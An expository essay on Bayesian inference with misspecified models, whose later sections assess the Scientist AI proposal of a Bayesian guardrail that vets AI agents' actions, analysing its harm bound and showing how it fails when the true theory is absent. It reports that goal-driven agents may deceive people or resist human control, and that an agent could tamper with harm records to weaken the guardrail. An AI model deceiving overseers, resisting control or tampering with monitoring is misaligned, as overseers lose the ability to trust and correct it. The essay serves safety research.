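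A predictive check can show that every candidate fits badly even if nobody has proposed a better one, as with the coin whose candidates were 0.1 and 0.2. Changing the prior over a fixed list cannot show this. An analyst could give the 250 hurricane programs any prior probabilities, and the posterior would still give no probability to a program that the language model did not write.

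## Is it rational to update on a model known to be false?

If a prior probability is the probability that a model is true, each of the 250 hurricane programs should have a prior of zero, because nobody thinks any of them describes exactly how hurricanes cause losses. The posterior probabilities are then undefined, because Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, points out that the axioms of probability require a probability of 1 for anything that follows from what one already knows, so a hypothesis known to be false must get zero. His example is a formula that sets a tropical storm's highest wind speed equal to α(1010 − X)ⁿ plus an error, where X is the storm's lowest air pressure and α and n are unknown. The formula rests on physically impossible idealisations, so scientists know before they collect any data that no values of α and n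 are exactly right. They still give these values positive prior probabilities, because a prior of zero would exclude them.

Morey and colleagues suggest reporting only the odds between models, because they consider models neither true nor false. Vassend replies that odds of 5 to 1 between two such models are just as hard to interpret.

### What the arguments for Bayes' rule assume

Philosophers usually defend updating by Bayes' rule, or conditioning, with one of two arguments. The first concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair by a person's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. David Lewis showed that anyone who plans to respond to evidence in some other way is open to a Dutch book made up of bets placed at different times. The argument assumes that people would trade bets at prices equal to their probabilities.

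Suppose someone assigns probability one half to a coin's chance of heads being 0.4, and one half to its being 0.6. They should then be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the chance is 0.4, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on 0.6. If they know that neither value is true, they know before the first flip that both tickets are worthless and that buying them at these prices will lose money.

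The second argument concerns accuracy. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditioning has the highest expected accuracy of any plan for responding to evidence, judged by the person's own prior. Accuracy here means how close the probabilities are to 1 for the true hypothesis and 0 for the others. If both coin models are false, both probabilities should ideally be 0. The total squared error is 0.5 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.98 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so the posterior gets less accurate as it becomes more certain. The theorem still holds because the expected accuracy is calculated from a prior that gives no probability to both models being false.

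Both arguments still work for forecasts of the flips themselves. An equal mixture of the two models assigns a probability to every sequence of heads and tails, and nobody can make a Dutch book against someone who uses those probabilities as betting prices and conditions on the results. But the person must be willing to bet at those prices. Under the mixture, the probability that between 45% and 55% of 10,000 flips land heads is less than one in a billion billion. Anyone who thinks the coin might be fair would refuse to sell a bet on that event at that price.

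The bound on total log loss holds for every sequence, so it requires no beliefs. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, object that such results only compare performance on past data and provide no information about cases not yet observed.

### The probability of being least wrong

A natural reply is that the prior describes which candidate is best, since one can be best even if all are false. Walker (2013), in *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*, defends Bayes' rule this way. He starts from forecasts, treated as guesses about the next observation. If the guesses do not depend on the order of past observations, de Finetti's theorem shows that they have the form of a Bayesian mixture of models. As De Blasi explains in *Discussion on article "Bayesian inference with misspecified models" by Stephen G. Walker*, this justifies the form of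 the calculation without assuming that the data really arise that way. The prior then expresses information about the pseudo-true parameter value, which identifies the best candidate, and updating is justified because the posterior concentrates there.

Vassend objects that the prior and the likelihood now concern different things. The model "heads has probability 0.6" gives a probability to each sequence of flips, but the statement "0.6 is the better of the two candidates" does not, because it is true of every coin whose probability of heads is above one half.

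Suppose we consider all head-probabilities between 0 and 1 equally likely. If 0.6 is the better candidate, the probability of heads on the first flip is 0.75, the average head-probability among coins for which 0.6 is better. The flips are also not independent in that case, since after one head the probability of another is about 0.78. After 5,060 heads in 10,000 flips, the probability that 0.6 is the better candidate is about 0.88, whereas Bayes' rule over the two models gives odds of about 10²¹ to one in its favor. The posterior probability of a false model is therefore not, in general, the probability that it is the least wrong.

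In Vassend's own proposal, the probability still attaches to the model rather than to a statement about it, but it expresses how likely the model is to be the closest to the truth among the candidates. This removes the conflict with the axioms but does not by itself justify the ordinary likelihood. Vassend suggests that under his interpretation it may sometimes be rational to use another measure of evidence or another updating rule. He also thinks the standard arguments for conditioning depend on interpreting a probability as the probability that something is true.

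Closeness to the truth also depends on one's aims. Vassend imagines an engineer who approximates the relationship between pressure and wind speed with a straight line to build something that can withstand storms. The engineer wants the largest error to be small. If wind speed is known to change only gradually with pressure, some steep lines cannot have the smallest maximum error, so their prior probability should be zero. If closeness instead meant the smallest gap anywhere between the line and the true curve, steep lines would deserve more probability, because they are more likely to cross the curve. Bayesians normally represent beliefs with a probability function and aims with a separate utility function. Vassend accepts that beliefs and aims mix here and argues that any ranking of false hypotheses must reflect some purpose.

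The ordinary likelihood is the same whatever the model is for. As long as the engineer's prior does not exclude the line with the smallest KL divergence, the posterior eventually favours that line, even if another line has a smaller maximum error.

The least wrong candidate can also depend on which data one collects. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² plus normal noise, and the candidates are straight lines. The least wrong line has a slope of 1 if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 if x is spread evenly between 1 and 2. Two researchers studying the process over these two ranges would become certain of different slopes. Specifying a range of x in advance fixes which line is least wrong, but its slope then describes the process and the sampling plan together.

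One might look for candidates that are approximately true instead of the closest candidate. Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, finds this idea hard to reconcile with Bayesianism, partly because several neighbouring values can be approximately true at once, so their probabilities of being approximately true could add up to more than one.

### Supposing that the model is true

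Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, keeps the usual calculation but reinterprets the probabilities. He starts with the likelihood. The chance of two sixes from two rolls of an unbiased die is 1/36, even if no unbiased die exists. People agree on this number because they suppose that the die is unbiased and reason from there. This account of conditional belief goes back to Frank Ramsey.

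For Sprenger, the prior and posterior probabilities of a hypothesis are the degrees of belief we would have in it, before and after seeing the data, if we supposed that one of the candidate models were exactly right. We can assign these probabilities while knowing that every candidate is false, and reporting them is not an offer to bet on the hypothesis.

Vassend objects that the proposal gives no guidance on how to evaluate such probabilities, because a false model is true in many imaginary worlds. He suggests using the world most similar to ours, which makes the proposal equivalent to his own. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, thinks this is basically right but that the technical details need correction. Sprenger welcomes the freedom in evaluating these probabilities, since subjective Bayesians already allow different rational priors.

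It is harder to say why these hypothetical probabilities should guide real decisions. If a coin lands heads 5,060 times in 10,000 flips and we assume its probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, we become almost certain that it is 0.6, but the same data are overwhelming evidence against the assumption. The Dutch book argument doesn't justify this, because bets conditional on the model being true are called off when it is false, and everyone gets their money back.

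Sprenger answers that all scientific models have this problem. An engineer who calculates a cannonball's path without air resistance has to correct the result using experience and judgement, and so does someone who uses a Bayesian model. He leaves open how to make the correction. His account explains well what the posterior means, but the reason to act on it has to come from evidence that the model is adequate for the purpose.

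### Updating as minimising a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker's derivation of the generalised posterior does not need a true model either. They choose the distribution that best balances fit to the data against closeness to the prior. Vassend's objection about likelihoods has less force here, because a loss function only has to connect the parameter to the data. Jewson concludes that the ordinary posterior remains valid under misspecification if one accepts this balance as the right way to judge possible beliefs.

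It is unclear whether the resulting posterior is a set of beliefs. For the coin with 5,060 heads, the probability of the 0.6 model is almost 1 with a learning rate of 1 and 0.62 with a learning rate of 0.01, and the derivation does not determine which number to use for a bet. To match the 0.88 probability that 0.6 is the better candidate, we need a learning rate of about 0.04. For a million flips with equally strong evidence of a bias, we would need about 0.004. So no fixed learning rate works for both sample sizes, and changing it as data arrive gives up order-coherence.

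A fixed learning rate can correct the interval for a single continuous parameter, but the reason to use that rate is the interval's coverage over repeated data sets. Jewson notes that the derivation itself does not guarantee that the uncertainty is meaningful.

### Making room for unlisted theories

These answers start from a list on which every model is false. The alternative is to extend the list until it might include a true one. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. The probabilities can then add up to one without anyone assuming that the original list is complete.

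The catch-all hypothesis, that every listed model is false, has no likelihood. Suppose a coin lands heads in 50 of 100 flips, the listed models have heads probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and the catch-all has a prior probability of 1%. The data favour 0.2 over 0.1 by about three trillion to one, but the catch-all's posterior probability could be anything from almost 0 to almost 1, depending on how well the unlisted models predict the flips.

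We can give the catch-all a likelihood by assuming that it means some other head-probability, with all values equally likely. The odds in its favour are then about 12 million to one, which is much better than near-certainty that the head-probability is 0.2. But the catch-all is now an ordinary model that assumes independent flips, and it still leaves out the possibility that a device records each flip twice.

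Sprenger also objects that if we know every listed model is an idealisation, the catch-all should get all the probability, which again gives each model a prior of zero. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if one could calculate a likelihood for the catch-all, including it would generally change the posterior substantially.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a way around the missing likelihood in 2016. They represent the catch-all by a set of possible probability assignments instead of a single one. Someone who thinks of a new theory splits it off from the catch-all and uses a second rule, alongside Bayes' rule, that keeps the ratios between the older theories' probabilities unchanged. Evidence people already had can then support the new theory. This describes well how scientists might revise a list of theories, but until the new theory arrives, only the ratios between the listed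 theories are definite, so in the example the ratio of three trillion to one would be definite but the adequacy of 0.2 would not.

Statisticians have tried to make the catch-all more concrete. De Blasi describes a method that multiplies each candidate distribution by a flexible curve. Under certain conditions, the product can recover any continuous positive distribution. But because a suitable curve can correct any candidate, the data can no longer identify the least wrong parameter value. He and Walker therefore estimate the parameter as if there were no curve, then estimate the curve separately for each parameter value. This helps measure how wrong the model is, but the posterior for the parameter is the same as it would be without the curve, so it can be just as overconfident.

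### A forecaster who cannot expect to fail

A Bayesian who takes the list of candidate models literally has no reason to extend it. In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who sees the result after each forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Such a forecaster is certain, for example, that it will rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the difference between each outcome (1 or 0) and its forecast has an expected value of zero, whatever happened earlier, so by the law of large numbers the average difference over a long series approaches zero with probability 1. The same is true for any infinite set of days selected using only information available before each outcome.

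Dawid's theorem holds even if the model is wrong, because its probabilities are the forecaster's own. Suppose someone uses the 0.4 and 0.6 models for a fair coin, and half of the thousands of flips with a forecast close to 0.6 land heads. The forecaster would still be certain that the forecasts will prove calibrated in the end. Changing the forecasts to 0.5 because of this record would mean abandoning the original probabilities. Dawid thought his theorem had destructive implications for the theory of coherence.

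Gelman and Shalizi make a similar point about a theorem by Joseph Doob, which shows that under mild conditions the posterior will concentrate on the truth with prior probability 1. The theorem still holds under a person's own probabilities when the truth is outside their model class, so that person assigns zero probability to the data that would mislead them.

In 2013, the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that Bayesians' certainty that they will reach the truth is a defect, even when they are open-minded. He considered hypotheses about an infinite sequence of results, and people for whom more data could always push the probability of a hypothesis above or below one half, however much they had already seen. He showed that such a person fails to reach the truth on a topologically typical set of sequences, yet gives that set a probability of zero. Belot concluded that Bayesian theory rules out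 a reasonable modesty about reaching the truth.

One reply is that topological typicality is a poor guide to what we should expect. In a topologically typical sequence of coin flips, the share of heads never settles but keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1, which nobody expects of a coin. Adam Elga argued in 2016 that the certainty of converging to the truth depends on countable additivity, the assumption that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up in the usual way. Bayesians who reject this assumption can allow that they may never converge.

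These replies weaken Belot's argument, but they don't help the forecaster with two coin models. The sequences that cause this forecaster's failure are the ones a fair coin ordinarily produces, and we don't need a theorem about infinite sequences to see that a person should take them seriously.

### Fitting and checking

A person can use the forecaster's calculations without sharing its certainty. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone has to rely on an agent whose interests may differ. Here the agent is an imaginary reasoner that has a prior and a likelihood and can learn only by conditioning. The principal is the scientist, who knows the model is false and has to check the agent's work.

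In 1980, George Box factored the joint probability of the data and parameters into the posterior and the overall probability of the data under the model. He used the posterior to estimate parameters, assuming the model, and the probability of the data to criticise the model. Conditioning therefore takes place within a model, and deciding to change the model does not require a posterior probability.

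Gelman and Shalizi accept that their degree of belief in a typical model is zero. They treat the prior as a testable part of the model rather than a statement of belief, and use it to stabilise estimates, much as non-Bayesians penalise large coefficients in regression.

One example comes from Gelman's work on American elections. The first model allowed Republican support to vary between states but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that this model fit the data poorly, so the researchers let the effect of income vary as well. They found that the gap in Republican support between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they added ethnic groups after the 2008 election, the new model also fit poorly, so they allowed for more complicated patterns. They never calculated the probability that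 any of the models was true.

Critics can ask why a check should count as evidence against a model if nobody has proposed a better one. In a 1995 textbook that Gelman and Shalizi quote, Mark Schervish argues that anyone willing to consider models beyond the current candidates should add them and recalculate the posterior. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody could list every distribution that might be correct. They also point out that early in the twentieth century, physicists knew from anomalies such as Mercury's orbit that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

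A more practical objection is that the final posterior doesn't account for the search that led to the model. Suppose an analyst checks 20 variables that have no effect and adds those whose individual p-values are below 0.05. If the checks are independent, there is a 64% chance of adding at least one. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for an added variable will generally exclude zero, because the variable was selected for its low p-value. Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build one larger model that contains the alternatives, which helps if the prior pulls small effects towards zero. But if the analyst uses the same data to choose the expansion and to estimate it, the posterior still leaves out part of the uncertainty.

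Deciding when a model is good enough also remains a matter of judgement. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* calls a model misspecified only if the analyst is unwilling to act as if it were correct, and says that a conventional Bayesian analysis is mostly not meaningful when the misspecification is serious. Gelman and Shalizi suggest looking for the particular errors that would spoil the inference one wants to make. If a check that would probably have found such an error finds none, that is a reason to rely on that inference, but not on everything else the model implies. According to a commentary in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that this philosophy is underdeveloped.

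## What follows for an AI that reasons with a Bayesian world model?

Gelman and Shalizi rely on a scientist outside the model who checks it and replaces it when it fails. Some researchers want to build AI systems that use a Bayesian posterior to decide whether an action is safe, perhaps before any person has reviewed the action. If every theory in the system's model class is wrong, the posterior probability that a dangerous action is harmless can approach 1.

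### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents trained to pursue goals may come to deceive people or protect themselves against human control. Their alternative, the Scientist AI, explains the world without acting in it. Its world model generates causal theories and gives each a posterior probability, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question.

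They expect people to use the system for research and as a guardrail for other AI systems. As a guardrail, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is low enough. They favour a Bayesian design partly because they expect it to prevent overconfident predictions by considering all the plausible explanations instead of committing to one.

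Bengio points out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that several causal models can fit even unlimited observational data equally well, yet may predict different effects for the same action. He therefore suggests rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones, this rule blocks every action for which the correct theory predicts major harm.

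### The harm bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove theorems based on this idea. They assume that a finite or countably infinite list of theories includes the true one, and that the true one has a positive prior probability. AI researchers call this assumption realizability.

Their first theorem covers independent observations from one fixed distribution, where the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1. For a proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm probability it predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the chosen theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one, because once the true theory has the highest posterior probability, any theory that predicts less harm has a smaller product. The theorem does not give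 the amount of data needed.

The second theorem allows observations to depend on earlier ones and on the system's own actions. The posterior probability of the truth may then never approach 1, but it rarely falls very far. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that it never drops below δ times its prior value. To see why, consider the reciprocal of the truth's posterior probability:

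(average likelihood over the whole class) ÷ (prior of the truth × likelihood of the truth)

Because the truth generates the data, the expected value of this ratio never increases. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a stock ever reaches 1/δ times its starting price is at most δ, since otherwise buying it and selling at that price would be profitable on average.

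The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a set of plausible ones. A theory is in the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set, so the highest harm probability in the set is never below the true one. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 10% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.005.

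This is hard to apply because nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit of program length. A theory of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, then has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. With such a small α, the plausible set would also contain copies of the leading theory with an added clause that tomorrow's action will cause a disaster. A 100-bit clause lowers the prior by a factor of only about 10³⁰, and no past observation contradicts it, so the guardrail would reject every action.

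That calculation is an inference, but Bengio and colleagues list the underlying problem as open. They note that harmless actions may count as harmful under some simple theories, no matter how much data there is, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

### The bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which an agent could play up to 25 times per episode. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten ones and zeros determined which features added to the reward. Rewards also varied randomly, with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. The agent started by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists.

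Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes. With α close to 0, the guardrail based on the plausible set rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that averages the harm probability over the posterior. When an arm's true harm probability was 50%, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated that probability.

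The threshold for rejecting an action also mattered. Even a guardrail given the true list allowed many explosions when it accepted harm probabilities of up to 10%, because a 10% risk in each of 25 plays gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

With 1,024 equally probable lists, the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if α is below about 0.00005. In this experiment the true list was always one of the candidates, so the results do not show how the guardrails behave when it is not.

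### When the true theory is missing

Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is not in the class, the posterior in the first setting still concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from it. This extends their convergence result, but the harm bound does not follow, because its proof compares the chosen theory with the one the posterior eventually concentrates on. If that theory is merely the least wrong, the guardrail's estimate is guaranteed only to be at least as high as that theory's harm probability, which may be far below the true one. The KL divergence depends on how well a theory predicts the observations, and a theory can predict them well while being badly wrong about a harm that has not yet occurred.

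For example, suppose an action has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and the class contains two theories with equal priors. The cautious theory gives the correct 50%, and the other gives 0.1%. Both predict everyday observations slightly worse than the truth does. The cautious theory's average log loss is 0.03 nats per observation higher than the truth's, and the other's is 0.02 higher, so the log odds shift against the cautious theory by an average of 0.01 nats per observation. With α = 0.01, it leaves the plausible set when the odds against it pass 99 to 1, or 4.6 nats, which takes about 460 observations on average. After that, the highest harm probability in the set is 0.1%.

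A smaller α only delays this. With α = 10⁻⁶, the cautious theory is dropped after about 1,400 observations, and with α = 10⁻³⁰, after about 6,900. Averaging the harm probability over the posterior works less well, because a guardrail that rejects actions with an average above 5% would allow this one after about 220 observations.

If the disaster happens and the system observes it, the odds shift by a factor of 500 towards the cautious theory. This shift is 6.2 nats, about as much as 620 ordinary observations provide, but it comes too late for a guardrail meant to prevent the first disaster.

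When two theories are equally wrong, such as models that put a fair coin's probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6, which one stays in the plausible set is a matter of luck.

The bound on total log loss does not help either, because it does not cover a disaster that is not yet in the data.

The true theory can also become implausible over time. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in that one predicts actual harm and the other predicts recorded harm. While the records are accurate, the data cannot favour either theory. If the recording process fails, perhaps because an agent tampers with it, the data will favour the theory about recorded harm. They suggest keeping α small enough for both theories to remain plausible and treating tampering as a harm, so that the guardrail can block the first attempt.

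### Safety relative to the posterior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops the proposal further. Developers first separate verified facts from claims, so that a web page is treated as evidence that someone made a claim, not that the claim is true. They then train a network to approximate the posterior probability of statements, without rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log odds of harm by more than a set amount.

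The main theorem concerns dangerous predictors, those whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm too much even with the guardrail in place. The probability that training produces one is at most the product of two numbers:

- the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss
- the factor by which training can increase that share.

The paper argues that both are small, although neither can be calculated directly. Serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, and nothing in the training rewards them. As an illustration, it imagines a chatbot that has to pass 100 safety checks with each of 100 users. If each check wrongly passes 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them do is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. (The theorem itself does not assume independence.)

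This guarantee is relative to the exact posterior, because the paper defines danger by the probability of harm under that posterior. The paper acknowledges that the posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. It excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and it leaves open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. It also separately assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough.

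In the example with two theories, a predictor that copied the posterior perfectly would report a risk close to 0.1% to every user who asked about the action. These errors would be coordinated because they all come from the same wrong theory, and training pushes the predictor towards them. This predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem, because the posterior also implies that the action is safe. This is an inference from the definitions, but it suggests that the argument that relies on coordinated errors being rare covers only departures from the posterior, not errors in the posterior itself.

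In response to a related worry, the paper notes that when the data leave a harmful mechanism uncertain, the posterior represents that uncertainty. This holds if the true model is among the candidates. In the example, the posterior loses its uncertainty after a few hundred observations, although nothing in the data shows that the action is safe.

### Can anyone guarantee that the truth is in the class?

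Supporters of the proposal answer that the class can be made large enough to contain a correct theory. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* lets theories be programs of any length, which can express every known scientific model. Bengio gives a similar argument but is confident only that the class contains a correct explanation, "at least one conceivable by a human". If the best theory people could conceive is still false, it is at most the least wrong one, and the harm bound does not apply to it.

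*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, argues that we cannot independently check the assumption that the class contains an adequate theory of the world, because doing so would require solving much of the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. It also says that the bound has "no graceful degradation" when the assumption fails.

The first point seems right for a system that has to deal with the whole world. The second is true of the published theorem, but the same proof gives a limited fallback. Suppose some theory in the class always gives the data at least 1/K of the probability that the truth gives them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, that theory's posterior stays above δ/K times its prior, so dividing α by K keeps it in the plausible set.

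K grows exponentially with the amount of data. If the theory loses 0.02 nats per observation, K is typically about 7 after 100 observations and about 500 million after 1,000. The theory must also be roughly right about harm, and the observations may not show whether it is. This argument could justify a guarantee for a short task with a good model, but hardly for a system that learns from most of what people have written.

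In their work on embedded agency, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point to a more basic obstacle. An AI system is part of the world it models, so a complete model would have to include the system and its own reasoning. A class of all programs could still include the truth, because a short program might generate a world that contains the system. But the system could not run that program in full, so in practice it would compare simplified theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* accepts that its exact posterior is generally intractable.

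### Theories that leave part of the world open

Bengio and colleagues, in their paper on the harm bound, suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations. People similarly imagine how a risky decision could go wrong without having to describe the whole world.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a more developed approach. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges an action by its worst expected result across the set. For example, a hypothesis can specify that every second coin flip lands heads and leave the other flips completely open. The true distribution only has to be in one of the sets, which is a much weaker condition than requiring one of the hypotheses to be a complete and correct theory.

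In the example with two theories, a hypothesis could allow the action's harm probability to lie anywhere between 0.1% and 50% and to change from one occasion to the next. No amount of everyday data would narrow that range, so the agent would act as if the risk were 50%. The drawback is that the agent is cautious wherever the sets of allowed probabilities are wide. Someone also has to make the sets wide enough, because a hypothesis that allows only 0.1% to 1% would be as misleading as a single wrong theory.

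There are more precise results for bandits, the kind of problem in the slot-machine experiment. In 2020, Tor Lattimore, Csaba Szepesvári and Gellért Weisz studied linear models with d features whose predicted rewards are wrong by at most ε for every action. They proved that a learner can try only a few actions and still find one whose reward falls short of the best by at most a multiple of ε√d. Kosoy later proved limits on learners' losses in bandits where each arm has a set of possible distributions.

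In these results, a small error in the model leads to a small loss, but only if the error stays within the limit ε for every action, including those that nobody has tried. In the example with two theories, the less cautious one is nearly right about everyday observations but wrong by a factor of 500 about the action that matters.

### When actions determine the data

A system that acts on its beliefs also influences the data it learns from. In 2016, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined the Berk–Nash equilibrium for such cases. In this equilibrium, every action is the best one given the beliefs, and the beliefs put probability only on the models that are least wrong for the data those actions produce.

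Suppose a system repeatedly chooses the dose x of a drug. The benefit is ln x and the average harm is x², so the best dose is about 0.71. The system knows the benefit, but in all its theories the average harm is θ times the dose, with normal noise. If it believes a particular θ, the dose it considers best is 1/θ. If it keeps giving the dose x, it observes an average harm of x², so the least wrong value of θ is x. Both conditions hold only when the dose and θ are 1.

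At this dose, the average harm is 1, twice the harm at the best dose. The theory also predicts a harm of exactly 1, so a check on the system's own data would find nothing wrong. Trying other doses would reveal the error, but a system that always gives the dose it considers best will not try them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* avoids this loop within a single training run by using a fixed dataset, but later runs may include observed consequences of earlier answers, so the loop could return from one version to the next. A guardrail also filters its own evidence, because nobody observes the result of an action it rejects. A mistaken rejection may therefore never be corrected, while a mistaken approval is corrected only after something has gone wrong. These are inferences that nobody has tested on a Scientist AI.

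### Neural networks outside their training data

Exact posteriors over such large classes are infeasible to compute, so the proposals approximate them with neural networks. In the 2025 proposal, the inference machine learns partly from synthetic data that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues expect it to approximate the posterior more accurately with more computing power, but the posterior itself can be wrong.

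Real data may also look unlike anything the world model generates, and the network's output can then differ unpredictably from the exact posterior. Suppose a network learns to estimate a mean from the average and standard deviation of 100 readings, and every simulated data set comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In training, the observed standard deviation is nearly always between 0.8 and 1.2. If the real readings have a standard deviation of 2, the exact posterior under the wrong model would still be centred on the average, although too narrow. The network's posterior might be centred anywhere, because the network was never trained on such an input.

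Patrick Cannon, Daniel Ward and Sebastian Schmon tested neural methods of this kind on misspecified simulators in 2022 and found that their performance could suffer badly. None of the countermeasures they tried prevented failure in every case. Comparing real data with simulated data can at least give a warning, as it would in the example.

Bengio considers missing theories the most serious kind of approximation error. If the network gives a plausible theory almost no probability, sampling theories from the network will not reveal the omission. He proposes searching more widely and making sure the network covers the theories people have already written down. This helps with theories that have a high exact posterior probability, but not with the cautious theory in the earlier example, whose exact posterior probability is itself tiny.

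### Which remedies could such a system use?

Of the remedies for overconfident posteriors, coarsening does the most to keep the cautious theory plausible. If the data never count for more than 100 observations, the other theory's lead stays below about 1 nat, and the cautious theory keeps a posterior probability of about 27%. But a system that learns no more from all its data than from 100 observations would be bad at science. The last column of the table is inference.

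| Remedy | What it needs | Would a Scientist AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | An estimate of the posterior's overconfidence | Rarely for questions about new harms. With w = 0.25, the cautious theory would leave the plausible set after about 1,840 observations instead of 460. |
| Coarsening | A guess at the size of the model's error | Someone could choose one, but a single limit would have to suit every subject. |
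| Bagging | Many posteriors from resampled data | Only at great cost, and it cannot correct an error that every resampled data set shares. |
| Robust losses | A loss that limits the effect of each observation | Yes, for true-or-false statements, but the posterior can still concentrate on one wrong theory. |
| Cut posteriors | Knowledge of which part of the model is suspect | Partly. Separating claims from facts shows which sources need care, not which theories are wrong. |
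| Stacking and predictive posteriors | Observed outcomes to score forecasts | Yes for everyday events, no for disasters that have never happened. |
| Model checks | A relevant statistic and data on it | Same as for stacking, and someone must have the authority to change the model. |
| Sensitivity analysis | Alternative priors and theories | Partly. It can bring back a listed theory that the posterior has discarded, but not one that nobody has listed. |
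| Infra-Bayesian hypotheses | A set of distributions that contains the truth | Perhaps in narrow tasks. Across the whole world, the sets may be so wide that they rule out most actions. |
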